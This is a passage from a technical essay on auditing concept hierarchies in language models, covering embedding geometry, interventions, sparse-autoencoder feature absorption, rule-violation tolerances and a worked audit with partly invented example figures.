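As a control, Park and colleagues shuffled the word vectors, which destroys the meaning of the categories. The right angles remained as long as every word in a narrow category was also used to estimate the broad one. When they instead drew a separate 70 per cent of the words for each category, the right angles remained for the real vectors but not for the shuffled ones, where the cosines were around −0.2. Words left out of the estimation averaged close to 1 for the real vectors and close to 0 for the shuffled ones, on a scale where 1 means full membership of the category.

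High dimension alone doesn't explain these last results, so Gemma-2B's vectors do seem to reflect real categories. The evidence for this is the recognition of new words, while right angles alone show little. The comparison for an elicited hierarchy should include invented ones with the same numbers of words and the same nesting.

Even a real hierarchy among the vectors needn't mean that the model derives one category from another. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, trace it to how often words appear near each other in text. Words closer together in WordNet co-occur more often, and the excess falls off roughly exponentially with the number of steps between them. In their idealised model of word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors from co-occurrence, the product of two words' vectors depends only on that number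 of steps. For a small tree of organisms, the fitted product is

f(d) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235d)

where d is the number of steps. "Bird" and "fish" are each one step from "animal", so the product of "animal" with the difference between "bird" and "fish" is f(1) − f(1) = 0. This right angle follows from word counts alone. Nava and Wyart also prove that the main directions of variation first separate the broad branches, such as plants and animals, and then the finer ones. They found this pattern in word2vec and in Gemma 2B's output vectors.

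Vectors can therefore form a hierarchy because the concepts occur together in the data, as birds and the outdoors do in photographs. Showing that the model uses the hierarchy requires an intervention at a layer that affects later computation. Park and colleagues' method covers only the last layer and categories whose members are single tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the analysis to intermediate layers and to longer names, such as "Babe Ruth" in the category of baseball players.

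### Swapping internal states between prompts

Rodriguez and colleagues intervened at intermediate layers. They ran a model on two prompts, such as one about birds and robins and another about birds and orchids, and copied part of the internal state from one run into the other. If that part records whether the second category belongs to the first, the model's answer should change to match the prompt that the copied state came from.

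Distributed alignment search was used to find which part of the internal state to copy. It learned a rotation of that state on 3,000 prompts, so that a few of the rotated coordinates would carry the information, and was tested on the remaining prompts. Copying worked best at the last token of the second category's name, around layer 10 in Mistral-7B and layers 10 to 20 in Gemma-2-9B.

A method that learns where to intervene can also create an effect that the model doesn't otherwise have. As a control, the method was trained to make the model answer with the arbitrary words "chart" and "view" instead of "Yes" and "No". It was always less successful at this, so the original result wasn't due to the method's flexibility alone.

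They then tested the learned intervention on pairs where similarity and category membership conflict, such as bird with penguin and bird with bee. These are the results for similarity based on human judgements:

| Model | Correct answers without intervention | Intervention worked, mixed pairs | Intervention worked, conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
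| Llama 3 8B | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

With the other measure of similarity, the drop was only 3 to 5 percentage points. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that similarity and category membership are entangled in the models' internal states. But an intervention counts as successful only if it produces the correct answer, and the models probably get more of the conflicting pairs wrong without any intervention. Some of the drop may therefore come from these errors. Comparing the output after each intervention with the model's own answer to the source prompt would separate the effect of the errors from that of entanglement.

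### Autoencoder features as handles

Sparse autoencoder neurons may not be the best targets for intervention, although they are convenient because each has a readable label and can be set to any value. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) summarises large evaluations by other groups. In one, prompting and fine-tuning were both better than raising the value of the most predictive autoencoder neuron at making a model mention a given concept while staying fluent and relevant. Across 113 classification tasks, a classifier trained on autoencoder neurons did no better than one trained on the model's original internal state.

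Peng and colleagues argue that autoencoders are more useful for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. The attributes in an elicited hierarchy are already known. If raising an autoencoder's "bird" neuron doesn't produce animals, the tester should first check that it produces birds, and then try a direction estimated from labelled examples.

### Feature absorption

The predictions can also fail because the autoencoder has split features between its neurons in an unexpected way. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) describes neurons that fail to fire where they clearly should, which it calls *feature absorption*. For example, a neuron for words that begin with "s" may not fire on "short" because a neuron for the word "short" fires instead.

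It follows from how autoencoders learn. A common version minimises the reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the activations, where λ sets how strongly the training favours few and small activations. Suppose the model represents a robin as u + r, where u is the direction for "animal" and r is a perpendicular direction for what is special about robins, both of length 1. The autoencoder can reconstruct this in two ways:

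| Solution | "Animal" neuron | "Robin" neuron | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| separate | 1, adds u | 1, adds r | 2λ |
| absorbed | 0 | 1.41, adds (u + r)/√2 for each unit | 1.41λ |

Both reconstructions are exact, but the second has a lower penalty, so training favours it for any λ above zero. The "animal" neuron still fires on animals that have no dedicated neuron, and its label looks correct to anyone who inspects only the inputs that activate it. In a Top-K autoencoder, absorption frees one of the k places for another neuron. Park and colleagues' geometry makes the problem likely wherever categories are nested, because the vector for a narrow category contains the vector for the broad one. They suggest looking for features that represent the difference between "bird" and "animal" instead of "bird" itself.

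When a robin activates the "robin" neuron but not the "animal" neuron, it is a counterexample to robin → animal in a table of neuron activations. The model may still confidently label the robin an animal, because the "robin" neuron also carries the "animal" direction. The suppression test fails too, since the "animal" neuron is already off for the robin and turning it off changes nothing.

To identify absorption, one can first ask the model whether a robin is an animal. If it answers "yes", the violation exists only among the neurons. One can then check whether the "robin" neuron's output direction overlaps with "animal" (the cosine is 0.71 in the example), and whether suppressing that neuron weakens the answer "animal" more than suppressing an unrelated neuron of the same size. One can also check the silent neuron's score before any cut-off. In Zhang and colleagues' first-letter experiment,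 the silent letter neuron usually had a positive score but missed the top k. A different activation rule would fix that, but not full absorption, which leaves no positive score to recover.

Chanin and colleagues couldn't solve the problem by changing the autoencoder's size or sparsity. Later designs change the training objective. *Matryoshka autoencoders* order their neurons in groups and train the first group to reconstruct the input as well as it can alone, the first two groups to do so together, and so on. Suppose the first group contains "animal" but not "robin". If "animal" doesn't fire on a robin, the first group leaves a squared error of 2, because both u and r are missing. If it fires, the error is 1. Absorption now adds 1 to the error and reduces the sparsity penalty by only 0.59λ, so it lowers the total loss only if λ is above about 1.7.

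In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B. They reported less absorption and more precise removal of chosen concepts than with standard designs, but slightly worse reconstruction. Matryoshka autoencoders are therefore better suited to testing implications between features. The checks above are still needed, because the broad features that training favours in the early groups may not correspond to the categories in the elicited list.

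### When observation and intervention disagree

If a rule has no violations on held-out inputs, but adding its premise doesn't produce the conclusion, the intervention may have failed. The tester should check whether the premise appeared and whether the same procedure works for a dependence known to exist. With a language model, the tester can create such a dependence by stating in the prompt that every dax is a fep, then check whether raising "dax" also raises "fep". If it does, but the procedure still fails for the elicited rule, the attributes probably occur together for another reason. The rule still describes the model's answers to similar inputs well, but there is no basis for expecting it to hold after retraining, editing or a change in the kind of input.

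Conversely, raising "bird" may reliably produce "flies" even though the model labels penguins as birds and doesn't label them as flying. The implication bird → flies is then false of the model, despite the intervention's result. The model may connect the two attributes by default and override the connection for penguins. An experiment that started only from descriptions of unnamed birds would miss this override. Repeating the experiment with penguins and ostriches as the starting inputs would show how far "bird" can be raised before the model labels them as flying, and whether real inputs raise it that far.

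## Deciding whether to reject, repair or keep the hierarchy

A model that labels penguins as birds but not as flying breaks the rule bird → flies. Someone who needs a rule the model never breaks should reject this one, but an editor sorting a picture archive may accept it, since the model gives most birds both labels. The tester therefore has to decide which exceptions, and how many, would make the hierarchy unfit for its purpose.

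No published work seems to propose a violation rate above which one should reject an implication about a trained model. Neighbouring fields use general cut-offs, but their experience suggests that no single number suits every use.

### Cut-offs in neighbouring fields

The nearest thing to a general cut-off comes from sociology. In *Set Relations in Social Research* (2006), Ragin treats a statement such as "democracies don't go to war with each other" as a claim that one set lies inside another, and measures it by *consistency*, which for yes-or-no data is the same as confidence. Below 0.75, he writes, it becomes increasingly difficult to maintain that even a very rough subset relation exists. This is a floor for social data, where almost every rule has exceptions. A model could deny that a quarter of birds are animals and still reach it. Ragin also considers the number of cases, and finds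 17 out of 20 more convincing than three out of three because only the former is significantly above a benchmark of 65 per cent.

Survey researchers have cut-offs for whole chains of implications. A *Guttman scale* orders questions so that a "yes" to one predicts a "yes" to all the easier ones. For example, a pupil who can subtract can presumably add. The scale's *coefficient of reproducibility* is one minus the share of answers that break the pattern, and the usual minimum is 0.90. A *coefficient of scalability* compares the errors with a maximum or with the number expected by chance. It should reach 0.60 "by arbitrary convention", a phrase quoted in *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data* (Linacre, 2000). Simulations in that paper show that both coefficients depend on how widely the people and the questions are spread, so data of the same quality can pass in one sample and fail in another.

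A high reproducibility score may also have little to do with the scale. In *Example of a Guttman Scale Analysis*, a university handout from CSUN, ten people answer five questions and 5 of the 50 answers break the pattern, so reproducibility is 0.90. But predicting the most common answer to each question, without using the scale, already gets 60 per cent right.

Database researchers have the same difficulty with *approximate functional dependencies*, rules that rows with the same values in some columns nearly always share a value in another. Wan and Han (2026) write in *Top-k Approximate Functional Dependency Discovery*, "No single θ works universally", where θ is the cut-off. The right value varies with the noise and distribution of the data, even between columns of one table. Rules with long premises also score well by accident on many measures, because each group contains few rows that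 could break the rule. *Measuring Approximate Functional Dependencies* (2023) compared 14 measures, when there was no clear guideline on which to adopt, and recommended one that corrects for this effect. Wan and Han avoid the cut-off by listing the k strongest dependencies. Such a ranking helps a tester decide what to examine first, but even the top-ranked rule may be too weak to keep.

A second study by the same researchers, *Strength Is Not Value* (Wan and Han, 2026), gives a more basic reason to distrust general cut-offs, which is that how nearly a rule holds does not determine how useful it is for a given purpose. Wan and Han planted known errors in three real tables and used each dependency to find them, in 1,155 runs. Stronger dependencies tended to raise fewer false alarms, and for one measure of strength the average correlation with precision was 0.81 to 0.88. But strength had no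 stable relation to the share of errors found, and one dependency with a strength above 0.98 found less than 1 per cent of them. This is partly because a dependency can expose an error only where several rows share the premise values, so that the odd one stands out.

### Exact, approximate and default readings

On the *exact reading*, A → B means that no input has A without B, so one confirmed counterexample refutes the implication. The best argument for this reading is that closures, the canonical basis and the concept lattice all assume it. If exceptions are allowed, two rules with few exceptions can imply a rule with too many to be useful, so most of the conclusions that make a hierarchy useful no longer follow.

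The main objection to rejecting a rule after one exception is that a large network probably has some exception to almost every interesting rule, so the result depends on how many cases are tested. A rule that fails once in every 10,000 cases where its premise holds has a 97 per cent chance of surviving a test on 300 such cases, but only a 5 per cent chance of surviving 30,000. Thorough testing would reduce the list to a few very narrow rules, and bird → animal would be rejected because the model treated some toy kites as birds but not as animals.

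Under the *approximate reading*, the rule can have exceptions up to a tolerance, which depends on the cost of a wrong inference. Suppose the picture editor can either ask the model whether each bird is an animal, at a cost of C per question, or infer it from the rule, at a cost of W whenever the inference is wrong. If v is the violation rate, inferring costs vW per bird on average, so it is cheaper than asking as long as v is below C/W, which is the tolerance. If a question costs a penny and a wrong label costs £1, the tolerance is 1 per cent. If a wrong label costs £100, it falls to 0.01 per cent, and certifying the rule takes about 30,000 birds without a violation.

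Other uses need a different calculation. If the editor uses the rule to find mislabelled pictures, by flagging every bird that isn't labelled an animal, the calculation should weigh false alarms against missed errors. In *Strength Is Not Value*, Wan and Han don't set these weights until they have to pick a single best dependency, and then they check whether other weights would change their conclusions.

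The approximate reading suits most practical purposes but has two weaknesses. Because the violation rate is an average, it can hide a subcategory where the rule always fails. A tester can also choose a convenient tolerance after seeing the results, so the tolerance has to be fixed in advance.

On the *default reading*, "birds fly" means that birds normally fly, and penguins don't refute it. Most human experts probably mean this when they describe a model. *Defeasible Reasoning on Concepts* (2024) aims to formalise statements of the form "all the objects in C1 are in C2, with some exceptions". *Rational Inference in Formal Concept Analysis* (Carr, Leisegang and colleagues, 2025) gives a logic for such rules in formal contexts. It ranks the inputs from most to least typical, and "A normally implies B" holds if all the most typical inputs with A also have B.

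Their procedure for ranking, ObjectRank, starts from a list of expectations. Here the expectations are that birds normally fly and that penguins normally don't:

| Input | bird | penguin | flies | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eagle | × | | × | 0 |
| teapot | | | | 0 |
| emperor penguin | × | × | | 1 |
| cartoon penguin with a jetpack | × | × | × | 2 |

The eagle and the teapot break neither expectation, so they get rank 0. Because the eagle is a bird, it settles the expectation about birds, which the procedure then drops. Of the two inputs left, the emperor penguin meets the remaining expectation and gets rank 1, and the cartoon penguin gets rank 2. The ranking therefore makes the flying eagle the most typical bird and the flightless emperor the most typical penguin.

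The rules "birds normally fly" and "penguins normally don't fly" can both hold, even though penguins are birds. But the logic limits when an added condition can remove a conclusion. If birds normally fly, and being brown isn't abnormal for a bird, then brown birds normally fly too. This matches the behaviour of a model that connects "bird" with "flies" and overrides the connection for penguins.

A default rule such as "birds normally fly" is almost impossible to refute. Carr and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on the table, the ranking built from a set of expectations always satisfies them. If "birds normally fly" is the only expectation, a table with one eagle and 99 flightless birds satisfies it, because the procedure ranks all 99 as exceptional. To make the rule testable, the tester has to decide which inputs are typical before seeing the model's answers, for instance from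 people's ratings of how typical each bird is, and then count violations among the typical ones. This turns the default rule into an approximate rule that applies only to typical inputs. New expectations can also cancel earlier conclusions, so the tester has to work out the derived rules again after every change to the list.

The exact reading is right mainly for claims that the model never does something. In an audit, it is best to convert an expert's statements about what normally holds into approximate rules that specify which inputs count as typical.

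### From counts to a verdict

For the approximate reading, the whole procedure has seven steps:

1. Before running the model on held-out inputs, write down the tolerance, the distribution of inputs and the number of tests, with some in reserve for repaired rules.
2. For each rule, count the violations, calculate the confidence interval and correct it for the noise floor.
3. Accept the rule if the whole interval is below the tolerance, reject it in its present form if the whole interval is above, and otherwise call it undecided.
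4. Test the derived rules that matter directly.
5. Examine the violations of each rejected rule and decide whether to repair or drop it.
6. Test repaired rules on new inputs.
7. Compare the resulting list with rival structures on the same inputs.

Simply subtracting the noise floor in step 2 gives too low a rate. Let w be the share of recorded premises that are false, and let f and m be the false-positive and false-negative rates for the conclusion. A violation rate of v among the real premise cases then raises the recorded rate by only (1 − w)(1 − f − m)v, so

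v = (recorded rate − noise floor) / [(1 − w)(1 − f − m)]

In the earlier example with a floor of 20.8 per cent, w was 0.279 and both error rates were 2 per cent. A recorded rate of 24 per cent would mean a violation rate of (24 − 20.8)/0.692, or 4.6 per cent. Asking about the premise twice lowered the floor to 2.5 per cent and raised the divisor to 0.95, so just subtracting the floor would give nearly the right rate. The floor is itself an estimate, so if moving it within its margin of error changes the verdict, the verdict should count as undecided.

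If the hierarchy is read as exact, the tolerance for counterexamples is zero, and no number of passed tests is enough to accept it. The verdict is "refuted" if a counterexample persists when the model is asked the same questions again, and "not refuted so far" otherwise.

### What the violations have in common

Two rules with the same violation rate may need different treatment, depending on which inputs violate them. If nearly all the exceptions to bird → animal are toys, the table probably lacks an attribute that separates toys from living birds, or the rule needs a narrower premise. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) measures each rule's accuracy only on the inputs it covers. An evaluator can divide those inputs further and calculate separate violation rates for toys, seabirds, owls and other groups.

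Exceptions scattered over unrelated inputs suggest noise. If they are noise, asking the model again will remove most of them. If they persist, the premise and conclusion are only loosely connected, and no small change will fix the rule.

An exception to a broad rule can also affect more categories than an exception to a narrow one. If animal → breathes fails, every category under "animal" may lose "breathes", whereas a failure of emperor penguin → penguin affects only what emperor penguins inherit. How many categories are affected depends on where the exceptions fall. If the model denies only that corals breathe, the rule still holds for every kind of bird.

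A repair can narrow the premise, remove attributes from the conclusion or delete the rule. Any of these can also remove rules that aren't on the list, because a canonical basis omits whatever its rules already imply. Suppose the list contains penguin → bird and bird → animal, and the tester deletes the second because the model labels a toy kite a bird but not an animal. Then penguin → animal no longer follows, even if the model labels every penguin an animal. The tester should list the derived rules that a repair removes and test those worth keeping. *Towards Collaborative Conceptual Exploration* treats counterexamples to accepted rules as expected when several experts answer, and includes a strategy for handling them.

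The repaired rule needs a test on new held-out inputs, because a repair can appear to work by chance. Suppose bird → animal has 9 violations in 300 cases, spread at random, and the table has 20 other attributes, each independent of the rest and true of about half the birds. Adding one of them to the premise leaves about 150 cases, and the chance that these include at most one of the nine violations is 10/512, or 2 per cent. With 20 attributes to choose from, there is a 33 per cent chance that at least one will appear to lower the violation rate from 3 per cent to about 0.7 per cent or less, although the true rate is still 3 per cent.

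The tester should also limit repairs. If a rule needs a new condition after every test, the tester should drop it, because the repairs are only producing a list of exceptions.

### Rivals on the same inputs

Even a list whose rules all pass may be a poor description of the model, since an empty list has no violations at all. The comparison with rivals therefore has to reward a list for what it predicts as well as penalise it for mistakes. One way is to take the partial rows described earlier, with about half the attributes hidden, and count how many of those the rules restore and how many of their additions are wrong. Here are invented results:

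| Structure | Hidden attributes restored | Additions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| elicited list, 40 rules | 61% | 1.2% |
| no rules | 0% | none made |
| elicited list with its attributes shuffled, average of 99 | 12% | 71% |
| standard taxonomy | 52% | 3.8% |
| ten most-used rules of the elicited list | 58% | 1.1% |

Shuffling swaps the attribute names in the rules, so that bird → animal might become flies → feathers, but keeps the number and shape of the rules. A meaningless list would have a 1 in 100 chance of scoring better than all 99 shuffled ones. If the real list doesn't clearly score better than them, the tester should reject the whole hierarchy, even if its rules have few violations.

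The standard taxonomy, such as the relevant part of WordNet, is a harder baseline to beat. If the taxonomy did as well as the elicited list, the list might still be true of the model, but readers would learn nothing from it that they couldn't find in a dictionary. The ten-rule list restores almost as much as all 40 rules, so it is the better summary for most readers. The other 30 rules are worth keeping only for readers who care about the narrow categories they describe.

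*Estimating chance reproducibility in Guttman Scaling* (Kenny, 1977) suggests two baselines for chance. One assumes that the items are independent, and the other also preserves how many items each respondent accepts. The second matters here because an input with every attribute can't break any rule, and neither can an input with none, like the teapot. A table made up entirely of such inputs would therefore fit any hierarchy.

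Some methods choose between rival structures without a fixed cut-off. Inductive item tree analysis, described in R Documentation's *iita*, generates several orderings of the items, estimates how many counterexamples each should have, and selects the ordering that best fits the observed numbers. This helps when the tester has several candidate hierarchies, but the method selects one even if they all fit badly. The final test of the chosen hierarchy also needs different inputs from those used to select it.

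### Fidelity in rule extraction

Researchers who extract rules from networks usually score the whole set by its *fidelity*, the share of inputs on which the rules and the network give the same output. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) calls this external fidelity and distinguishes it from internal fidelity, which requires the rules to follow the model's decision process. A held-out test of implications checks only external fidelity.

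Perfect fidelity is possible but may not be useful. *NN2Rules* (2022) breaks a network down completely into rules, so the full list agrees with the network on every input. A shorter list agrees less often, but the first few rules account for most of the agreement. The choice between the 40-rule and ten-rule lists involves the same trade-off.

High fidelity can also come from matching the model only on the easy part of the task. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear approximations to networks that predict numbers. Some matched their network closely but missed its gains in accuracy over simpler models, and several predicted the data worse than linear models trained directly on that data. The corresponding check for a hierarchy is to score it separately on inputs where the model's answers differ from the standard taxonomy.

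*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) counts a simple rule as a faithful substitute for a model if it meets all four of these criteria: its graded outputs correlate with the model's at 0.85 or more, its accuracy is within 3 percentage points of the model's, its kappa is at least 0.8, and it still matches the model after an intervention that preserves only the components the rule names. The study calls these thresholds descriptive and reports how many rules would pass at other correlation and accuracy thresholds. A test of an elicited hierarchy could similarly list which verdicts would change if its tolerance were halved or doubled.

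### Abstraction Alignment

Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2024), in *Abstraction Alignment*, score a model against an entire human hierarchy. They attach the model's output probabilities to the matching categories and add them up towards the top, so the value of "flower" is the sum of the values of poppy, rose, tulip, orchid and sunflower. Three measures use the results:

- *Abstraction match* is the average fall in entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, from one level to the next one up.
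- *Subgraph preference* is the share of inputs on which the highest value in one part of the hierarchy exceeds the highest value in another.
- *Concept co-confusion* is high when the model often divides its probability between the same two categories.

Suppose three images each get probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for three classes. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.95 in every case, but it falls by different amounts one level up:

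| Classes | Values one level up | Fall in entropy |
|---|---|---|
| three species of tree | trees 1 | 0.95 |
| shark, whale, dolphin | fish 0.6, aquatic mammals 0.4 | 0.28 |
| three unrelated things | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0 |

Boggust and colleagues applied the method to an image classifier with 100 classes in 20 groups and an accuracy of 67.7 per cent. The classifier was confident of a single class or group in nearly half of its decisions, and these included only 18 per cent of its mistakes. Decisions in which its confidence was spread over at least four unrelated categories made up almost a quarter of the total and included half of the mistakes. Grouping babies, boys, girls, men and women as "people" removed 74 per cent of the uncertainty about images of them. The group "vehicles 2" removed little, probably because the dataset's designers had allowed exactly five classes per group and split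 the vehicles arbitrarily. For that group, and perhaps for sharks and whales in small pictures, it makes more sense to revise the human hierarchy than to count the result as a fault in the model.

A second case study tested BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 models on occupations and places, using WordNet as the hierarchy. In an older test, which compared one specific answer with one general answer, BERT-large preferred the specific place 42 per cent of the time. Comparing all the more specific answers with all the more general ones raised the figure to 97 per cent. Part of this rise may reflect the number of words on each side, since the highest of many probabilities tends to be higher than the highest of a few. The method also showed that the models often confused "lawyer" with "painter", which are far apart in WordNet.

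The third study examined labels that people had assigned to hospital records, using a hierarchy of 21,116 disease and procedure codes. Four medical coding experts found that "other" and "unspecified" codes occurred together too often. The World Health Organization had already made its codes more specific in the next edition, so this hierarchy had also needed revision.

These measures complement a count of violations but can't replace it. Because a category's value is the sum of the values below it, "bird" can never score higher than "animal", and the rule bird → animal holds by construction. The method can show that the model's confusions cross the hierarchy's boundaries, but it can't show that the model doesn't apply "animal" to a toy kite. The method also has little to measure when the model is confident. Seven experts took part in the language and medical studies, and Boggust and colleagues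 didn't compare the method with alternatives.

### An audit from start to verdict

Suppose the picture editor wants to infer caption labels from a hierarchy elicited from a hypothetical language model. Asking the model a question costs a penny and a wrong label costs 50 pence, so the editor can tolerate wrong labels in up to 2 per cent of inferences. The editor draws captions at random from the archive, no two about the same subject, then asks the model about each cell several times and takes a vote. The plan allows ten tests, including tests of repairs. Each test uses a 99 per cent interval, and each limit of the interval is wrong at most 0.5 per cent of the time, so the chance of any wrong verdict across the ten tests is at most 5 per cent.

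The audit covers four listed rules and one derived rule, seabird → animal, which follows from the first two:

| Rule | Premise cases | Violations | 99% interval | Noise floor | Interval less floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seabird → bird | 800 | 8 | 0.3–2.3% | 0.8% | 0–1.5% |
| bird → animal | 1,500 | 60 | 2.8–5.5% | 0.3% | 2.5–5.2% |
| lives in water → lays eggs | 600 | 78 | 9.7–16.9% | 0.6% | 9.1–16.3% |
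| bird + nocturnal → hunts | 90 | 2 | 0.1–9.9% | 0.5% | 0–9.4% |
| seabird → animal (derived) | 800 | 7 | 0.3–2.1% | 0.6% | 0–1.5% |

After the votes, the errors are rare enough for plain subtraction to be accurate.

*Seabird → bird is kept.* Noise alone would produce about six of the eight violations. Without the noise correction, the upper limit of 2.3 per cent would have left the rule undecided, so the editor checks the noise floor on a separate set of repeated answers. The floor is between 0.7 and 0.9 per cent, and the rule is kept at either value.

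*Bird → animal is repaired.* The rule fails in its present form, but 55 of its 60 violations are captions about ornaments, toys and logos, which make up only 70 of the 1,500 cases. The table has no attribute for such things, so the editor adds "man-made", with a column for its absence, and changes the rule to bird + not man-made → animal. The new rule has 5 violations in the other 1,430 cases, but because those cases suggested the repair, the editor also tests it on a new sample. That sample has 4 violations in 900 cases. After subtracting the floor, the interval runs from 0 to 1.1 per cent, so the repaired rule passes.

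After the repair, seabird → animal no longer follows from the listed rules, because they don't imply that a seabird isn't man-made. The rule still holds within the tolerance when tested directly, presumably because the archive has few toy seabirds, so the editor adds it to the list as a separate rule.

*Lives in water → lays eggs is rejected.* Its violations persist when the questions are repeated, and they include whales, seals, otters, live-bearing sharks and water lilies. Whales and dolphins are the largest group, with 19 of the 78 violations. Excluding them would still leave 59 violations in 581 cases, about 10 per cent. The rule does much better than chance, since 70 per cent of all captions lack "lays eggs", but it is wrong far too often for the editor's purpose.

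*Bird + nocturnal → hunts is undecided.* With 90 cases, the result is compatible with an exception rate anywhere from almost zero to one in eleven. A new sample of about 850 cases with at most ten violations would certify the rule. If nocturnal birds appear in 0.5 per cent of captions, collecting that many cases would take about 170,000 captions. For a smaller archive, it takes less work to ask the model about each nocturnal bird. The editor keeps the rule on the list, marked as undecided, but doesn't use it to derive anything else.
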